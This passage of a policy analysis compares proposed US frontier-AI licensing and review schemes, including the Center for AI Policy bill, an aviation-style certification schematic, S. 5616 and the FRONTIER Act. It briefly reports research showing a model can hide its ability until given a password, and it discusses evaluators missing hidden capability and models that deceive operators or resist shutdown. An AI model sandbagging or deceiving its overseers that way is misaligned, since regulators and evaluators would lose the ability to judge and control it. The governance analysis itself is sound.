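Mowshowitz answered no to all five, but allowed that some future technique might make the proofs possible. He saw the tier as a formal way to ban systems that nobody knows how to make safe, which he supported in principle. He objected that the drafters had not specified where the ban begins. The threshold matters because it could be low enough to ban useful models or so high that it bans nothing.

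### How much power should the agency have?

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the think tank Abundance Institute, called the bill "shocking in its authoritarianism" in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* and noted that it had no sponsor in Congress. Green-Lowe replied on July 8, 2024, in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, that the critique was "deeply misleading." Some of their disagreement is about facts, and Mowshowitz's reading of the bill helps resolve it.

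The first dispute is over the bill's breadth. Chilson wrote that the agency would govern everything "from weather forecasting to weapons," and Green-Lowe answered that the bill explicitly exempts weather models. By Mowshowitz's account, weather forecasting is on the list for the fast-track form, so Chilson overstated the bill's breadth and Green-Lowe slightly understated it. The two-page form is a small burden compared with four full applications, but the agency still has to accept it.

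They also disagreed about emergency powers. Chilson wrote that the administrator could shut down the whole frontier AI industry for six months on his own authority. Green-Lowe said that the powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. Even if Green-Lowe is right, an appointed official could still close an industry for two months. The president could go further by declaring an emergency, which could last up to a year without Congress, and then suspending permits, seizing model weights, restricting access to hardware or imposing a general moratorium. Chilson pointed out that agents could destroy equipment and physically remove people from buildings.

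Mowshowitz said he hated states of emergency, but he asked what critics would want a president to do about an AI system that posed an imminent threat, and whether they expected Congress to pass a law in time. He assumed that a president would act anyway and preferred to have the power written down. That is a reasonable argument for some emergency power, but it doesn't show that the power needs to last a year or that it should include a catch-all for any other action "consistent with this statutory scheme."

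The letter does not respond to Chilson's complaint that the agency could attach arbitrary conditions to permits. Mowshowitz, who supports licensing, shared much of that concern. He wrote that once officials can score a company's reputation, following the rules no longer entitles anyone to a permit, and an administration could deny one to Elon Musk or lock out newcomers. But he didn't think fixed rules would solve the problem, because a company can obey every technical requirement and still behave recklessly. Rules that leave no room for judgment, in his view, have to be much stricter for everyone. He wanted more specific requirements than the Center had written, with some discretion for unexpected cases.

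Chilson's best evidence is the agency's power to rewrite its own rules. He described a "one-way ratchet" that makes rules easy to tighten and hard to loosen, and the text largely supports him. A court could weaken or set aside a stricter definition or scoring criterion only with clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. The agency would also have to review its high-concern thresholds by September 1 each year and fix any that are inadequate. Mowshowitz noted that it has no comparable duty to check whether they are still necessary. This matters for a fixed compute threshold like 10^24, because more ordinary models cross it as chips get cheaper.

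Under a clause that Mowshowitz reprinted, an urgent rule could take effect without the usual waiting period, but Congress could still strike it down under the Congressional Review Act, the law that lets it overturn agency rules. Chilson overstated this when he wrote that the bill tries to exempt the administrator from the Act. Another clause, which is harder to defend, concerns rules that Congress has already rejected. An agency normally can't reissue such a rule in substantially the same form, but the bill would treat a rule as different if one important threshold or consequence changed by 20%. If Congress rejected a permit threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the agency could reissue the rule with a threshold of 8 × 10^24. Mowshowitz called this "shenanigans" and wanted the clause removed.

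He still judged the draft to be serious and thoughtful. An acquaintance who had worked on political causes outside AI called it "a very good v1" but thought creating a new agency was a serious mistake, because an existing one would already have the staff and enforcement systems. Robins was more worried that the bill was too weak, since so much depended on officials who believed in its purpose. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, rejected the whole scheme as an unconstitutional prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it occurs.

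### Why open-weight models would fail

A company that sells access to its model over the internet could in principle meet the deployment criteria, though they are demanding. Heron's developer can keep logs, block access from particular countries and switch off the servers. If it published the weights instead, it could not trace the copies, keep them out of particular countries, stop people from retraining them or shut them down. Its evidence of alignment would also lose most of its value, because anyone with the weights can train away the good behavior.

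Mowshowitz counted an open-weight model as failing five of the eight considerations. If all eight counted equally, a perfect score on the other three would give it 37.5%. Under the bill, the agency may not reject such models automatically and must weigh the benefits of open, collaborative development against the risk that nobody can withdraw a model later found to be dangerous. Mowshowitz found this close to absurd. He thought that any sensible criteria would rule out publishing the weights of a high-concern model, and that an exception for open models would defeat the law's purpose. He added that anyone who sees no serious danger in these models should oppose the entire bill, not just its treatment of open weights.

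Chilson objected that open-source projects would have to verify every user's identity and make sure that each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest." Green-Lowe called the claim about tracking users false, and replied that open-source projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to apply the safety rules fairly. This doesn't really answer the objection, because the criteria for high-concern models do include tracing and knowing who the customers are, and a fee waiver does little for an applicant who can't meet those criteria. Chilson was wrong only in applying the point to open-source projects in general, since the developer of a small open model would not need a permit.

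The broader case for open models is independent of this bill. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), submitted to the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, argued that whether a model is open or closed is not the main driver of its risk and should not lead to different legal duties. It cited decades of experience with open-source software. The digital rights group CDT (2024) warned NTIA that broad regulation of open models based on speculative risks could undermine democratic values. NTIA credited open models with a wide range of benefits and noted that potential risks and benefits both grow as models advance.

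Applying the same duties to open and closed models would not protect open models under the Center for AI Policy's bill. The bill doesn't penalize openness as such, but it requires every developer to be able to monitor and recall its model, and developers who publish weights can't. To protect open models, Congress would have to drop those requirements for everyone, give open models an exception, or decide that being able to recall a model matters less than the Center believed. Experience with ordinary software supports the last option for models that can do limited harm. It is much weaker evidence about a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because a patch can repair a software flaw but can't take knowledge back from people who already have the model file.

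The middle tier has the opposite gap. A developer could publish the weights of a medium-concern model that scores 79% on the relevant benchmark. If someone else then retrained it to score 81%, that person might need a permit, but the original weights would already be widely available.

### The 2025 revision

In March 2025, *CAIP Calls for Mandatory National Security Audits* (2025) urged the Trump administration to require third-party national security audits of AI. The Center rebuilt its bill around the same idea and released it on April 29 as the Responsible AI Act (Center for AI Policy, 2025). The new version exempted narrow systems and developers that spend less than $1 billion on training. That threshold was roughly ten times the cost of a frontier training run in 2024, so the law would have covered very few companies, perhaps none at first, depending on whether it applied to a single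 training run or to all of a developer's runs combined.

For the companies that remained, independent auditors would take over the role that the 2024 bill gave to judges. A developer would hand its model to an auditor, who would make the most detailed assessment of its safeguards and certify that they were sufficient to prevent a catastrophe. A new Frontier AI Administration would review the audit, demand more safeguards if necessary, and issue the deployment permit. This would still be a licensing system, because the developer would have to wait for the permit before deploying the model.

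Green-Lowe said in a spring 2025 fundraising post that the revision was meant to be "more Republican-friendly," with less bureaucracy and administrative law. He also said that companies that invite outside evaluators today can restrict what the evaluators see, and often give them a preliminary version of the model and too little time. He argued that if the law required a satisfactory audit before release, evaluators could insist on proper access and report their concerns honestly. The government office would be small, with special powers to recruit people who could tell a good audit from a bad one.

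Several other changes addressed the objections of critics in 2024, whether or not the Center intended this. Chilson had complained that selling or even giving away a single covered chip without the right form would be a crime. The revised bill placed a reporting duty on wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialized AI chips in a quarter. It also added compensation for innocent parties to the emergency powers, and it let private groups sue over an AI disaster only if they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damages.

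The Center's announcement mentions permits for deployment but none for training. If the bill had no training permit, the company could have built Heron without presenting its forecast or its plan to halt, and used the model internally before any auditor saw it. Anderljung and colleagues gave theft and internal use as two of their main reasons for licensing development as well as release. Minimum security standards for data centers would have partly addressed theft, but would have done little about a company that used a dangerous model carelessly in-house.

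AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that letting developers pick their private auditors creates a conflict of interest, and proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that the insurer loses its own money if it misjudges the risk. An auditor that rejects too many models may lose clients. The Center's proposed agency could counteract this by refusing weak audits, but to recognize them, its staff would need much of the expertise that the private auditors were supposed to supply.

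*Model Legislation* (2025) describes the Center's revised bill as "relatively ambitious" by the standards of Congress but roughly the minimum needed to protect humanity. Green-Lowe conceded that a worldwide moratorium on superintelligence research would probably do more against existential risk, if anyone could enact and enforce it. Congressional aides gave his staff blank stares when they raised a ban or a pause, but invited them back when they raised mandatory audits. By then the Center had about $150,000 in reserve and was spending $133,000 a month. It soon shut down for lack of funding, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

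Private verification reappeared in the FRONTIER Act, which the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) outlined in July 2026. The government would license the verifiers, and every very large frontier developer would have to retain one for continuous assessment, with access to unredacted records. A verifier that concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to a cabinet secretary, who could then consider an emergency order. Models themselves would not need a license, so the government would have to act to stop a release.

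## How would certification modeled on aircraft have worked?

The Center for AI Policy's bill would have left each permit to a panel applying scoring rules that nobody had written yet. *Certified Safe* instead proposed that the company and the regulator agree on a list of requirements for each model before the final tests began. The company would then have to meet every requirement, as an airplane manufacturer does for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

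Cole Salvador, then a Harvard undergraduate, wrote the report in August 2024. It describes a process in detail but contains no legislative text. It proposes a Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy that would review only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Heron, the 3 × 10^25 FLOP model that needed four permits under the Center's bill, would normally be exempt.

### How an airplane gets its certificate

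A manufacturer needs a type certificate for the design and a production certificate for the factory before it can mass-produce a new airplane. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026), a public summary, lists separate duties for the manufacturer and the agency at every stage.

The manufacturer starts by briefing the agency on the design and submitting an application. For a new type of aircraft, the agency sets up a type certification board, a group of its own managers that agrees on a schedule and deals with serious problems. Early in the project, the manufacturer and the agency agree on the certification basis, the list of rules the design has to meet. According to the FAA's *Type Certification* (2023), the order that agency staff follow, the application date determines which version of the rules applies. Once both sides accept the list, the agency won't add new policy to it, except to correct an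 unsafe feature that it has already made other projects change. The manufacturer therefore knows most of what it has to prove before it builds the prototype.

The rules are very specific. *Certified Safe* gives the example that after takeoff, a twin-engine airplane must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent from 400 feet upward. Emergency lights must work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. If a design has a novel feature that the rules don't properly cover, the agency writes a "special condition" for it. The Airbus A380, the world's largest passenger airplane, had 32 of them, including one for the stairs between its decks.

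The manufacturer then writes a plan that matches each rule with a test, analysis, inspection or simulation, and the agency has to accept the plan. Before the certification flight tests, the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires the manufacturer to show that the airplane meets the structural rules, finish the ground tests, confirm that the prototype matches the design, and give the agency a signed report on the test flights it has already made. The FAA's pilots also fly the airplane to check the manufacturer's data.

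*Certified Safe* chose this process partly for its safety record. US commercial aviation had suffered only two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. Type certification accounts for only part of that record, because pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also prevent crashes. The death count also excludes the 346 people killed abroad in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified the plane, and in 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a fraud charge connected with that certification.

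### Five phases and their gates

An FAA and industry handbook, the *CPI Guide*, divides type certification into conceptual design, requirements definition, compliance planning, implementation and post certification. The AI schematic also has five phases, but they are organized around the training run. Each of the first four ends at a "gate" that the company can't pass without the agency's approval.

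| Phase | Closest step for an airplane | What the company needs to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | First briefing | A report of planned training compute |
| Before training | Application, certification board | A training authorization |
| Training | Agreeing on rules and tests, building the prototype | A finished model, a certification basis and a test plan |
| Compliance showing and finding | Ground and flight tests | A deployment card and safety instructions |
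| Post-deployment | Keeping the airplane airworthy | Nothing, but the agency can revoke approval |

During ideation, the company would talk informally with the agency about which features it could later show to be safe. Most projects would leave the process at this stage because they would use less than 10^26 FLOP. The agency could still require a smaller project to continue if it had an unusual design, such as a new architecture that gets more capability from the same compute.

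A larger project would usually get a certification board. Unlike the FAA's board, this one would include independent machine learning experts as well as agency officials. The company would send it an application with five parts:

- a full description of the model's architecture and training data, and of where the company plans to deploy it;
- a training timeline, with the exact number of operations;
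- forecasts of the model's test scores at checkpoints during training, with error ranges and the reasoning behind them;
- safety measures for the training run itself, strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the forecast;
- evidence that the data centers are secure enough for a model of that ability.

The agency could certify data centers in advance according to the attackers they can keep out, from moderately skilled thieves to foreign intelligence services. This would take the place of inspecting airplane factories. A model is a file that anyone can copy perfectly, so the agency would check that the file is protected from theft rather than that each copy is made correctly.

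If the board accepted all five parts, the agency would issue a training authorization. Inspectors would visit during the run to check that the company was using the data, compute and security it had promised, but their main job would be to compare the model's scores with the forecasts.

### What happens when a forecast is wrong

Suppose the company that built Heron plans a successor with ten times the compute, 3 × 10^26 FLOP. On 40,000 chips the run takes about three months. One of its tests measures how many planted flaws a model can find and exploit in a piece of software. As in Heron's forecast, each tenfold increase in compute adds 12 percentage points, so the company submits these figures:

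| Point in the run | Compute so far | Forecast score | Agreed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 40% | 35–45% |
| One-third | 10^26 FLOP | 46% | 41–51% |
| End | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 52% | 46–58% |

The company trains in a data center that the agency has approved for models scoring up to 60%, which leaves a small buffer above the final range. At the first checkpoint the model scores 43%, and training continues.

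If it scores 48% at the second checkpoint, it is still within the range and the company has nothing to explain.

If the partly trained model scores 58%, it has already exceeded the forecast for the finished model, and the company has to revise its estimates. The model would finish at about 64% at the old rate of 12 points per tenfold increase, or about 72% if it kept improving as fast as it had between the two checkpoints. Both figures exceed 60%, so the company would have to strengthen its safety and security measures. The board could pause the run, especially if the new forecast would have led it to refuse authorization. At $2 per chip per hour, two idle weeks would cost about $27 million.

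If the partly trained model scores 36%, the revised forecast for the finished model is about 42%. Training can continue, but the company has paid for more security than it needed. The agency should also check whether the low score understates the model's ability. The testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do, and researchers have shown that a model can imitate a weaker one until someone enters a password. Under the schematic, testers therefore use techniques such as fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) at each checkpoint to bring out hidden ability.

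A company that forecasts too high pays for security it doesn't need, while one that forecasts too low risks a pause. Submitting a very wide range probably wouldn't help, since the company would need security to match the top of it. The company can budget for extra security, but a pause could lose it the lead in an industry where, according to *Certified Safe*, no lead lasts more than a year. A sensible applicant would therefore forecast high, which the regulator would also prefer.

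The usual scaling laws predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and *Certified Safe* concedes that translating loss into test scores may miss abilities that appear suddenly. Those abilities were one of the main reasons for wanting a license. Checkpoints are probably more useful as warnings than as proof that anyone understands the model. They can reveal a failed forecast while there is still time to stop, but only for abilities that somebody tested.

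### Agreeing on the list, then testing against it

While the model trained, the agency would take the lead in writing the certification basis and the company would plan the experiments. This overlap would save time, but the company would have committed a large sum to training before seeing all the requirements, whereas an airplane manufacturer has them before it builds. Federal regulations would contain the general requirements from the start, so the late additions would mostly be special conditions. For instance, if checkpoints showed that the model would be able to browse the internet by itself, the agency might require it to obey robots.txt files, which list the parts of a website that automated visitors may not access.

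Under the schematic, requirements should be demonstrable, specific and comprehensive, but these aims conflict. A maximum error rate on a bias test is specific, but a model can pass the test and still discriminate in ways the test doesn't cover. A rule that a model "must not discriminate" covers all discrimination, but no experiment can show that a model meets it. *Certified Safe* suggests that early lists of requirements might lean toward broad principles while regulators gain experience. That may be realistic, but it gives up much of what makes the FAA's rules useful.

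It also contains no actual list, on the grounds that a sufficient one would probably be longer than the report. The FAA's rules for commercial space launches limit the expected number of casualties to 0.0001 for certain hazards combined. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for an AI model.

Even so, agreeing on the experiments in advance would have helped the company whose trial with 40 amateurs was inconclusive. If the agreed list had required the trial to rule out a ten-point gain, the company would have learned while planning it that it needed about 250 volunteers. The agency would still have had to justify the ten-point threshold.

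After training, the company runs the experiments and sends in results as they become available. Some requirements need their own safety case, an argument that the requirement is met, as well as a score. For these, the schematic suggests a method from safety engineering that breaks a claim into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. A company might argue that its chatbot won't help someone make a pathogen because the model refuses such requests, attempts to get around the refusals fail, and staff would notice and close the account of anyone who kept trying. Each part would need its own tests.

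The agency would have full access to the model, including its weights, and would repeat a sample of the experiments, preferably without telling the company which ones. The board would also consider the results as a whole, since a model could meet every item on the list and still be unsafe.

A company whose model failed a requirement could offer more evidence, change the model or change the planned release. Changing the model would mean repeating much of the testing. A narrower release might be easier. For example, a model that failed a requirement for public chatbots might still qualify for use by a few vetted laboratories. A company that wanted to publish a model's weights would face harder tests, because testers would have to consider what outsiders could do by retraining it.

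The deployment card would then list the permitted uses, and all others would be illegal. The schematic treats internal use as a form of deployment with its own requirements, so the company couldn't lawfully use Heron's successor for research as soon as training ended.

Approval wouldn't need regular renewal, but the company and the agency would periodically retest the model with the latest techniques. The company would report accidents and near misses, and inspectors would check that it was following the card. The company could fix a newly discovered weakness without taking the model offline, provided it told the agency. If the model turned out to be dangerous, the agency could order a recall, much as the FAA grounded the Boeing 737-9 MAX in early 2024 until inspections were complete. As with the Center's bill, that power would have little effect once the weights were public.

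### Does 10^26 catch the right models?

Compute is known before training and correlates with capability, and a training run large enough to matter is expensive and hard to hide. *Certified Safe* took the figure of 10^26 from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report runs above that size.

In August 2024, no known model had crossed the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The best estimates put the largest on the order of 10^25, and compute for frontier training was growing more than fourfold a year. On that trend, the largest runs would have passed 10^26 by the end of 2025. It is hard to say how many models exceed it now, because most developers don't publish their training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) noted in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that outsiders didn't know whether OpenAI's o1 and o3 exceeded it.

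A fixed compute threshold also becomes less effective over time. According to *Certified Safe*, better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, by December 2026 a company could match an August 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP using only about 9 × 10^24, less than a tenth of the threshold, and would not need approval.

Hardware creates the opposite problem, because chips deliver about twice as much computation per dollar every two years, so more companies can afford to exceed the threshold. Together, the two trends would cut the cost of a given capability by a factor of about 256 in four years. A model that cost $150 million in 2024 would cost roughly $600,000 in 2028, close to the $1 million that the report cites. The regulator would have reason to lower the threshold to catch cheap but dangerous models, and also to raise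 it to avoid reviewing developers with only a few chips.

The training threshold of 10^26 operations began to look doubtful almost immediately. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers and does better on many tasks when it has more time. A training threshold doesn't count that extra computation. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and a few months later o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought it unlikely that either small model had crossed the threshold. They also asked whether dozens of small models working together are less dangerous than one big one.

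Even counting the compute used to develop a model has become harder. Training after the initial phase of text prediction used to take about 1% of the total, but by mid-2025 observers put its share at 10 to 20%. Companies also use existing models to write training data for new ones. If a developer uses 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP for initial training, 1.2 × 10^25 for later training and 10^25 for generating data, the model needs approval only if the law counts the compute used to generate data. A regulator could write a rule for this case, but it would need others for runs that crash and restart, failed experiments, and models that keep learning after release.

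*Certified Safe* would let the agency change the threshold. It also suggests tiers, with light reporting duties for smaller models and full certification for the largest. Another option is to add a minimum cost, as in an amended version of SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It covered only models above 10^26 FLOP that also cost at least $100 million in compute. A minimum cost keeps small companies exempt as compute gets cheaper, but it doesn't extend coverage to capable models below the compute threshold.

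A law could also refer directly to dangerous abilities, as the Center for AI Policy's benchmark rule did in part. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that this gives companies a reason not to look for those abilities. Mandatory tests reduce the problem, though a company can still run them badly.

Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed covering companies instead of models. Their sample text applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Congress can follow company spending more easily than changes in training methods, startups would be exempt, and a large developer couldn't avoid the rules by making its model smaller. But a spending trigger would miss Brad Smith's example of a cheap, dangerous model built by an academic. Ball and Ramakrishnan would accept some such gaps to concentrate scarce government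 expertise on the biggest developers.

A spending trigger also fits awkwardly with aircraft certification, because it identifies a company and not the product that needs approval. Ball and Ramakrishnan took no position on licensing, but they doubted that safety is a property of a model at all. They imagined a developer with a highly capable autonomous model that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has some. Each might pass its own review, but together they could be dangerous. The schematic would partly address this by certifying a model for a particular setting, though it excludes the larger systems that developers build from several models. A workable compromise would use spending to decide which companies must report to the regulator, and capability tests to decide which of their models need full certification.

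### The five problems the report could not settle

*Certified Safe* lists 13 challenges and calls five of them "deep," meaning that approval regulation can't succeed without significant further work on them. It still concludes that none looks insurmountable. The schematic solves none of the five, though it makes progress on some.

Letting the agency adjust the decaying threshold is better than fixing it in a statute, but the report has no rule for when to raise or lower it.

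A company might also deploy a model without approval, by secretly using it in-house or by getting one model certified and selling a different one. Inspectors would follow the training run, so the company would struggle to hide the model's existence, but it could easily copy the file. The report cites Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. Regulators learned this in 2015 when an employee defied instructions and told them. The report recommends protecting and rewarding whistleblowers and doing more work on hardware that can verify what a company trained.

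The report also argues that developers would behave well because their models become outdated within a year, so they would soon need the agency's approval again. This argument is convincing for ordinary commercial competition, but less so for a company that thinks it is about to build something immensely valuable. The report acknowledges that secret use would be most tempting in that situation.

Two more of the deep problems are writing a complete list of requirements and finding experiments that reliably show a model meets them. The schematic specifies who should do this work and when, but not how. Regulators may assume that future harms will resemble past ones, and separate requirements can miss failures that occur only in combination. The report's overall optimism is hard to share because the report itself says that the list is unlikely to succeed without significant investment in better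 methods.

The schematic addresses the fifth problem, the time and cost that approval adds, more than any other. The company and the agency plan the tests during training, the agency checks results as they arrive, and both can reuse standard instructions for common tests, as the FAA and manufacturers do. The report doesn't estimate how many months of delay would remain. It cites the drop in the FDA's median review time for a new drug, from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, as evidence that regulators get faster with practice. But AI developers were releasing a new generation of models every one to two years, so even an 11-month review could take up most of the time before the next generation.

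## What changes when a model may be released unless the government objects?

If a model can't go on sale without a license, a slow regulator can delay it indefinitely. A law can avoid this by letting the developer go ahead unless the government objects by a deadline. Four US senators settled on that design in December 2024, although they had started with a license requirement.

### The April 2024 framework

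On April 16, 2024, U.S. Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King sent the leaders of the Senate's AI working group a letter and a two-page framework that dealt only with the risk of AI helping people develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Reed's office, called it the first congressional framework devoted exclusively to extreme risks and said it covered only models nobody had built yet.

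Developers would have had to notify an overseer before starting a training run, but would not have needed permission. They would have needed a license to release the model, and licenses were tiered by risk. A low-risk model could be open source, while a riskier one might be available only to vetted customers. This left more room for open models than the Center for AI Policy's bill from a week earlier, provided that someone could reliably tell low-risk models from high-risk ones.

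The senators listed four possible overseers:

- an interagency body like the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for threats to national security;
- the Commerce Department, which already had a standards institute and an export-control bureau;
- the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories and is used to handling nuclear secrets;
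- a new agency, on the grounds that frontier models don't fit neatly into any existing agency's work.

Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King asked for comments on their framework by May 17. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with loss of control over advanced AI, replied that day. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) praised the framework but recommended that it cover more than misuse, because an autonomous system that nobody can control could cause a catastrophe even if the people using it meant well.

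### From license to objection

Senators Romney, Reed, Moran, King and Hassan introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, on December 19, 2024. That Congress had two weeks left, so the bill had no realistic chance of passing. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Hassan's office, described the bill as based on the framework, but the bill dropped the license.

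| | April 2024 framework | S. 5616 |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Four options | New office in the Commerce Department |
| Before training | Notify the overseer | No notice or permission required |
| Before release | Obtain a license | Run the government's test and send in the results |
| If the government stays silent | No release | Release |
| What the government can do about a risky model | Restrict who gets it | Prohibit its deployment |

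In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), the director of the Center for AI Policy "strongly" commended a bill that required no permits, although in April the center had proposed requiring four.

Eight named agencies would each have had to lend the new AI Safety Review Office at least one employee, making it partly an interagency body. The office could also have hired up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules. The bill would have authorized $50 million, less than half the cost of a frontier training run at the time.

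A model was covered if it met three conditions. Its training had to use more than 10^26 operations. It had to be either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear development, radioactive materials or cyber operations. And it had to be "accessible to users in the United States." The third condition is badly drafted. Taken literally, it would cover a new model only after its release, too late for a pre-deployment review. A court would probably read it to mean a model that the developer intends to offer in the United States, since the review would otherwise apply to almost nothing.

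The Commerce Department would have sent Congress any recommended changes to the definition at least every two years, based on what models could do. Congress would still have had to enact them.

Developers didn't need permission to train, but they had to follow government standards for red-teaming and cybersecurity during development and report on how they did so. Owners of data centers that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second, the capacity of 100,000 of the chips used in the earlier examples, had to report where those centers were. The 40,000 chips that trained Heron's successor, the hypothetical 3 × 10^26 FLOP model, would have fallen well below that cutoff, so the office might have learned about the model only when the company was ready to sell it.

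### The government's test

The office would have had a year to design a single evaluation, which each developer would run on its own model. It could have required tests only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. A cyber test would still have detected some dangerous autonomy, because a model that can break into a computer network by itself should do well on it. But the office couldn't have required a test of whether a model deceives its operators or resists shutdown. The senators had added radiological weapons to their list since April, but not the loss of control that MIRI was worried about.

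The evaluation had to compare the model with a baseline, defined as a person's ability to create one of these threats without access to a covered model. The trial with 40 amateurs makes roughly this comparison. Under the bill, though, the control group might be allowed more than a search engine, because a chatbot trained with 9 × 10^25 operations isn't a covered model and its help could count toward the baseline. As these smaller models got better, the baseline would rise and each new covered model would appear to add less danger. This fairly measures what one model contributes, but a series of models just under the threshold could make people better able to create these threats without the office reviewing any of the models.

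The office would also have written standardized rubrics, lists of criteria for judging whether a model had "sufficient safeguards" against dangerous outputs. A model able to explain how to culture a pathogen could pass if it reliably refused to do so. Like the Center's bill, this one left the actual safety standard to be written later. Congress was to receive the rubrics within a year of the bill's enactment.

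### Does the developer have to wait?

Apparently not, unless the Commerce Department wrote a rule to make it wait.

A developer would run the test, notify the office in writing and submit the findings. The office could then do nothing or open a review. It would have to finish any review within 90 days of accepting the notice and report the result within another five days. The bill calls this a "pre-deployment review," which suggests that the model stays off the market in the meantime. However, the bill expressly forbids deploying a model only if the office has already prohibited it. The company could therefore release Heron's successor the day after sending its notice, and if it published the weights, a prohibition three months later could not recall them.

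Another clause lets the Secretary of Commerce set timelines for the test and the notice. A rule requiring notice 100 days before release would close most of this gap. The developer still wouldn't need a license, because it could release the model on day 101 if it had heard nothing. The 1938 drug law, which gave the FDA 60 days to refuse, had a similar weakness.

After the 90 days, the office seems to lose its power over the model. It can prohibit a model only after a review, and only a developer's notice can start the first review. If researchers discovered six months after release that the model could help design a nerve agent, the office would have no obvious way under the bill to reconsider it.

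Relying on notice also weakens the penalties. Anyone who knowingly deploys a prohibited model faces up to 10 years in prison. But a company that never sends a notice can't receive a prohibition, so it risks only a fine of up to $1 million a day and a lawsuit by the attorney general. Zvi Mowshowitz had found the same flaw in the Center's bill.

### Who loses when the evidence is unclear?

Suppose the company with the 40 amateurs submits its inconclusive trial. If the office doesn't open a review, the model stays on sale, whether the officials were satisfied, short of staff or looking at another model.

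If the office does open a review, the outcome depends on the rubrics. The Under Secretary who runs the office can prohibit a model only after determining that it "poses insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security. Under one possible rubric, a model would fail unless its developer had ruled out a ten-point gain in success. The company's model would fail, because the trial was too small to rule that out. The same model would pass under a rubric that required the trial to have demonstrated such a gain before a model could fail. Both rubrics seem compatible with the bill. The office could therefore have moved much of the burden of proof to developers through its rubrics, but only for models it chose to review.

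Even after an unfavorable finding, the Under Secretary "may" prohibit the model but doesn't have to. The Under Secretary must explain any prohibition. The developer can then submit more material and get a second review within 90 days, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who also has 90 days. A company that lost, asked for another review, lost again and then appealed could wait 280 days for a final answer, about as long as the drug reviews that seemed too slow for AI. But the office would impose this long a delay only on models it singled out, whereas a licensing agency would delay every covered model until it finished its review.

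Unlike the framework's tiers, the bill doesn't let the office attach conditions to a release. If a model were too dangerous for the public but safe enough for a few laboratories to use, the office would have to prohibit it and wait for the developer to submit a narrower plan.

### When developers certify themselves

S. 5616 at least allowed an official to block a release in advance. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (S. 3312, 2023) relied on self-certification. It concerned "critical-impact" systems, which the version introduced in November 2023 defined by uses such as criminal justice and running critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department would set testing standards, and the organization deploying a system would certify compliance. The organization couldn't issue a certificate that reasonable care would have shown to be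 false. The Secretary of Commerce would act only after learning of a violation, and would first order the organization to fix it.

California's SB 1047 also relied on self-certification, but it started earlier, before training. The June 2024 text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024) let a developer decide for itself that a planned model qualified for an exemption. The developer then had to certify its reasons to a state office under penalty of perjury. A developer that made an honest mistake could avoid liability by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and shutting the model down until it complied with the full rules. Those rules required a shutdown capability, a written safety protocol and annual certification, and they barred developers from starting training if an unreasonable risk remained.

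SB 1047 was stricter than S. 5616 in one respect when the evidence was inconclusive. An earlier draft of SB 1047 exempted a model only if the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, which the June text softened to "reasonable assurance." A trial with 40 amateurs would probably meet neither standard. But the company would have judged its own evidence, at least until the state sued.

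### Licensed verifiers and emergency orders

Under later proposals, developers may still proceed unless the government objects, but the government can object to training and internal use as well as release. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, July 2026) relies on licensed private verifiers instead of a government-designed test. It requires a verifier for "very large" developers, defined as those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years.

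Unlike S. 5616, the bill defines how safe a model must be. A developer's precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. If a model had a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 10,000 people, it would cause an average of ten deaths a year. A verifier who simply compared averages could approve the model if it was also expected to save 50 lives a year through better medical diagnosis. Many people would reject that trade if the people at risk had not agreed to it.

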